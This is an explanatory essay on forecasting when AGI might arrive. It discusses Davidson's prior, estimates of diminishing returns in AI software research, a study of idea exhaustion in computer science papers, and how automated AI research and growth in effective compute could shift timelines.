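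The ambiguity also affects what researchers should do. A solver who knows how hard the problem is never benefits from returning to an abandoned approach, but one who doesn't know can. In the example, the solver should work on the first approach for 1.06 units and then on a second for just as long. By then the problem looks harder, so the first failure looks less like a sign of a bad approach, and the solver should spend a little time on both before thinking up a third. Wu shows that if hard problems just take longer to solve, the solver never stops thinking up new approaches, however long the failures continue. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops.

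In Wu's basic model, every new approach has the same chance of being sound, however much the solver has learned from earlier ones. Real researchers surely choose better approaches as their understanding improves, so part of the difficulty should fall. The model isolates changes in belief, which can be large even when the problem stays the same.

### When the definition moves

Changing the definition of AGI moves the threshold without any discovery. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that this had already happened. One said that ten or twenty years ago, anybody who saw a single program write poetry, describe images and write code would have called it AGI. Alexander agreed that people had expected something more exciting than language models, and so had redefined the term to mean at least human-level ability.

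A definition that gets stricter as AI improves acts like a negative c. With m equal to 1, a threshold that rises by 41% per doubling of research cuts the chance per doubling from 5% to 2.5%, as in the first table. If the threshold rises as fast as the technology improves, m + c and the chance are both zero, and AGI would never arrive under that definition, however capable AI systems became.

By contrast, adopting a looser definition suddenly lowers the threshold, regardless of how much research has been done.

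A fixed definition such as Davidson's avoids these shifts. But his covers virtually every cognitive task, so AI systems would count as AGI only once they had caught up with people at the tasks they do worst. By then, they might long have outperformed people at most other work. Another reader pointed out that AI systems are already far better than people at some things and far worse at others, so the two may never be roughly equal.

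## What does AI research's own record add?

Direct measurements suggest that research gets harder in AI, as it does in chips and crops, so φ is probably below 1 there too. The measured rate depends on what counts as research effort, and none of the measurements shows how much progress AGI requires. The abilities of AI systems now give forecasters better evidence about that, so the constant chance per doubling matters less than it did when Davidson published his report.

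### Returns to software research

The closest thing AI has to a transistor count is software efficiency, which doubles when a new version of a program does the same job with half the computation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to data of this kind. They write it as:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. As before, φ is 1 − β. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The economists focus on the ratio λ/β, which they call r. When λ is 1, r equals the output exponent m.

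One of their data sets is the record of Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its chess rating into efficiency by counting about 99 points as one doubling. The series rises fairly steadily except for a jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added neural networks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, lists Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five kinds of software. The last column of the table gives the φ that each estimate implies if λ is 1.

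| Software | r | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Every estimate of φ is below 1. The estimates of m for AI software fall between those for the US economy (about 0.4) and transistor density (about 5). Computer vision is the most relevant of the five to modern AI, but its estimate of r is imprecise, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought adds that, in preliminary work at Epoch AI, r for language models is at least as high.

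Allowing for duplication raises φ. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32 and a φ of 0.68. Without duplication, the same r would give a φ of 0.2. The model treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, but even a β ten times smaller would leave φ just below 1.

These numbers are easy to misread, because writers on a possible "intelligence explosion" care about whether r is above 1, not whether φ is. Forethought imagines AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers and two months, and the next takes 3 papers. After the first doubling, twice as many AI researchers fit on the same computers, so they write the 3 papers in a month and a half. Progress speeds up even though research is getting harder. If the second doubling took 6 papers,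 progress would slow down. Davidson's derivation only requires φ to be below 1, which is true in both cases.

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This can't test whether φ is below 1, because two positive growth rates always give a positive r, and a positive r always converts to a φ below 1. The evidence for a φ below 1 is that efficiency has not improved faster and faster as the field grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If φ were 1 and those staff were the only input, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have become at least ninefold the next year and 81-fold the year after. The estimates of efficiency growth it collects range from 1.5-fold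 to 10-fold a year. The paper concludes that φ for AI and other software is below 1 unless AI systems themselves speed up the research.

### Researchers or computers?

That test works only if the staff of leading companies are the right people to count. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field is new, narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones, because the narrow ones start from a smaller base. For computer chess, a researcher could count only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software.

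The table shows how much this matters for AI. It divides efficiency growth by effort growth, using two of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect: 3-fold a year for basic training and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model.

| What counts as effort | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 3-fold | r if efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers, at Davidson's rate | 11% | 10.5 | 22 |
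| Staff of leading AI companies | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Those staff and the computers they use for experiments | 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The last row follows Cunningham's method, which averages the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. For illustration, it gives staff a third of the weight and assumes that computing for experiments grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year. The value of r varies tenfold between rows, although the software is the same. In the top row φ is above 0.9, close to the point where Davidson's derivation fails. The speed-up test is also much weaker with that count. A φ of 1 would have raised yearly growth from threefold to ninefold over six and a half years, and the published estimates are too rough to rule that out.

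Leaving out computers is probably a mistake, since AI researchers learn most of what they know by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers and experiments may be strong complements, in which case hiring more people without buying more chips would achieve little. An attempt to use changes in their relative prices to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive.

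Better data might not settle this soon, because staff, chips and efficiency have all grown together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the transformer as an example. This network design, which underlies today's language models, is one of the methods whose gains grow with computing budgets.

Erdil and colleagues show how badly this kind of overlap can damage an estimate. In Bloom's data for the US economy, the number of researchers and total factor productivity have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 yearly figures are only about as useful as three. The estimated effect of the number of researchers on productivity isn't even statistically significant at the usual level. Erdil and colleagues say that people who believe researchers drove American growth must have other reasons for believing it, and they extend the criticism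 to Bloom's other fields. The statistical criticism is fair, but it seems a weak reason to doubt that chips improve because engineers work on them.

### Efficiency at what?

If the estimates settled on an r of 1.4, that would seem to fill a gap in Davidson's calibration, which assumes that a doubling of research is worth the same in AI as in the fields he compares it with. If a given percentage rise in technology were equally promising in every field, and the comparison fields resembled the US economy, the chance of an AGI breakthrough per doubling of AI research would rise from about 5% to about 17%. The range of estimates of r for computer vision would put it between 10% and 27%.

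But this treats a 1% saving in computation as equal to a 1% rise in the productivity of a whole economy, and there is no reason to think they are. The same r would fit a search model in which the chance of passing a fixed threshold grows with every doubling. Researchers can measure efficiency only on a task that some system already performs. The Stockfish record shows how much less computation it now takes to play chess at a given standard, but nobody could work out from it how much computation AGI needs.

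A further limit, according to Forethought, is that most of the economic value of recent AI has come from new abilities rather than from doing old things more cheaply, and new abilities are much harder to count. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, in which case no gain in efficiency would make up for a missing ability.

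### Seven million papers

A different approach is to look for signs of exhaustion in what researchers write. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted the nouns from the titles and abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025, and treated each noun as an idea. An idea counts as established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It counts as dead after three years in a row without meeting that standard, though it can come back later. The number of active ideas is the number that have ever been established, minus those that are dead.

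They split the record at two breakthroughs, the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. In each period, the number of active ideas climbs along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but towards the end of each period the number dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching a new ceiling.

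Lu and colleagues explain this by crowding. Researchers rush into whichever approach has just succeeded, and the next breakthrough has to come from ideas that approach has not incorporated. Since 2017 the keywords in computer science papers have become more concentrated on a few topics, and over the whole period more than half of all moves between branches of the field were into AI. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes. This account differs from Jones's recipe model, where the stock of ingredients only grows. It also suggests that cumulative effort is an incomplete measure, because ten thousand people working on one approach search less widely than the same number spread over many.

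The most recent part of the pattern is the least certain. The researchers call the period since 2022 "too thin for a definitive claim". It covers only a few years, and an idea must be absent for three years to count as dead. The data also come from a database copy made in December 2025. Whether a noun was established in 2024 depends on papers from 2025, and some of those were probably still missing, which would make the latest counts too low.

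The fitted curves also warrant some caution. Each has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains about six yearly counts, so such a curve could fit almost any set of counts. The severe drop after the transformer is based on more years of data, but it is a single case.

Most importantly, vocabulary doesn't measure capability. A noun can disappear because researchers agree on a single name for something, and a new one may stand for a major discovery or a minor variant. Published papers also omit whatever companies keep secret. The severe drop in active ideas during the transformer period overlaps with the years in which METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. If AI research was running out of the ideas that matter for AGI, this didn't show in the systems' performance.

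Even so, if the pattern is real and the chance of a breakthrough depends on how many ideas are active, that chance would rise after each breakthrough and fall as the field exhausted it. Whether a forecaster would notice depends on how fast research effort grows. The three breakthroughs came about five years apart. If total research doubles every six and a half years, each doubling contains roughly one full cycle, and the ups and downs mostly cancel. If it doubles every year, as hiring at the leading companies might suggest, a whole doubling could take place while the field is exhausted, and the chance of a breakthrough would be much lower than in the previous doubling. If each exhaustion is also worse than the last, the average chance would drift down too, though three cycles are too few to establish that.

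### When AI systems do the research

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that AI research probably gets harder, as research in other fields does. They say the "big unknown" is how far AI systems will automate research.

Genewein and colleagues compare the rising difficulty of research with the growth of computing, using Bloom's figure for chips. Keeping up the same rate of improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and hiring and training them took more than four decades. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, developers could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after little more than a year, because the effective supply of computing grows about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that rising difficulty will perhaps be only a minor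 obstacle. They grant that the argument covers only the thinking part of research, and that artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments. This exception is large in AI, where experiments use most of the research computing.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether automation already outweighs diminishing returns in AI research. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising lately.

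Under Davidson's rule, automation would not change the chance of AGI per doubling of total research, but it would fit many more doublings into a year. At 3.5% per doubling, a total that grows by 11% a year gives about a 0.5% chance of AGI each year. If artificial researchers made the total grow tenfold in a year, the chance for that year would be about 11%. That figure depends on how much AI work counts as one researcher-year, which the mathematics results of 2026 did not settle.

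### When the prior stops being useful

Davidson says his method applies when people are deeply uncertain how hard a project is and have no close precedents or deadline to go by. Even then, it isn't useful if better evidence exists. For example, there is no use in working out a prior for the next iPhone's release date when Apple has already announced it.

He gives two common reasons for setting the prior aside. One is that progress can be measured, as with transistor counts. The other is that a project has clear precursors. For example, there would be obvious signs long before anyone built a large civilisation on Mars, so a prior might help only to predict when those signs would appear.

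Davidson's method also has trouble when there is a known upper limit on the computing AGI needs. He imagines someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. The method would make AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 operations, near the bottom of the range. If the person became 95% sure about the upper limit, AGI would be more than 50% likely by 10^21. The distribution has such a long tail that the chance of exceeding 10^40 can be low only if much of the probability is near the start.

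His prior leaves out even the mild observation that the best AI systems are still some way from AGI. Readers who thought in 2021 that this observation ruled out AGI for five years could use his estimate that assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, which lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Much of the drop comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, which alone would cut 8% to about 5.5%. The rest presumably comes from his averaging over several rules, because the rules that made early AGI most likely lose weight when it doesn't arrive.

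By his definition of AGI, that assumption has come true, so 4.6% is roughly what the person he imagined, isolated since 1956, should believe at the start of 2026. That number is strange now because the rule counts the last five years only as failures, though they also produced systems that write most of the code at leading AI companies and prove famous conjectures.

Both of his reasons for setting the prior aside now apply in part. The first applies to the rate of progress, which METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index measure, but neither scale has an agreed threshold for AGI. The second applies because AI systems that carry out research are a plausible precursor.

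### How forecasters work now

Forecasts in recent reports usually start from measurable inputs. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for the computing a dollar buys, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also count improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, and estimate growth of more than 30-fold a year. To illustrate what such growth achieves, they compare two OpenAI language models released about four years apart. GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which could barely write coherently.

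To estimate a date for AGI from these rates, we also have to assume how much effective compute it needs. If it needs between a thousand and ten million times the effective compute of today's leading systems, it would arrive in three to seven years at tenfold growth a year, and in two to five at 30-fold growth. As with METR's time horizon, a large error in the assumed threshold shifts the date by only a few years.

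It is less clear whether abilities keep pace with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow in proportion to effective compute, by only a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in it, or at any rate in between. This is the same linking assumption, applied to a better-measured quantity. They recommend extrapolating from scales that combine many tests, such as Epoch AI's, and warn that errors compound so quickly in exponential forecasts that a median date may not be useful for decisions.

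The trends could also stop. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have so far depended on growing amounts of computing, and shortages of power or capital could limit that growth. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They expect some of these additions to come from extending current methods, but consider a true paradigm shift nearly impossible to forecast.

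A prior like Davidson's is still useful there, because a forecaster has little to go on for a breakthrough with no trend behind it except how often such efforts succeed. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that extending present methods will produce AGI by 2036, and who uses Davidson's 4.6% for the case where it doesn't, gets a total of about 62%, so the prior adds hardly anything. Someone who gives present methods only a 10% chance gets about 14%, and nearly a third of that comes from the prior. Davidson's 4.6% is for AGI as a whole, so the chance of finding a single missing ingredient might well be higher.
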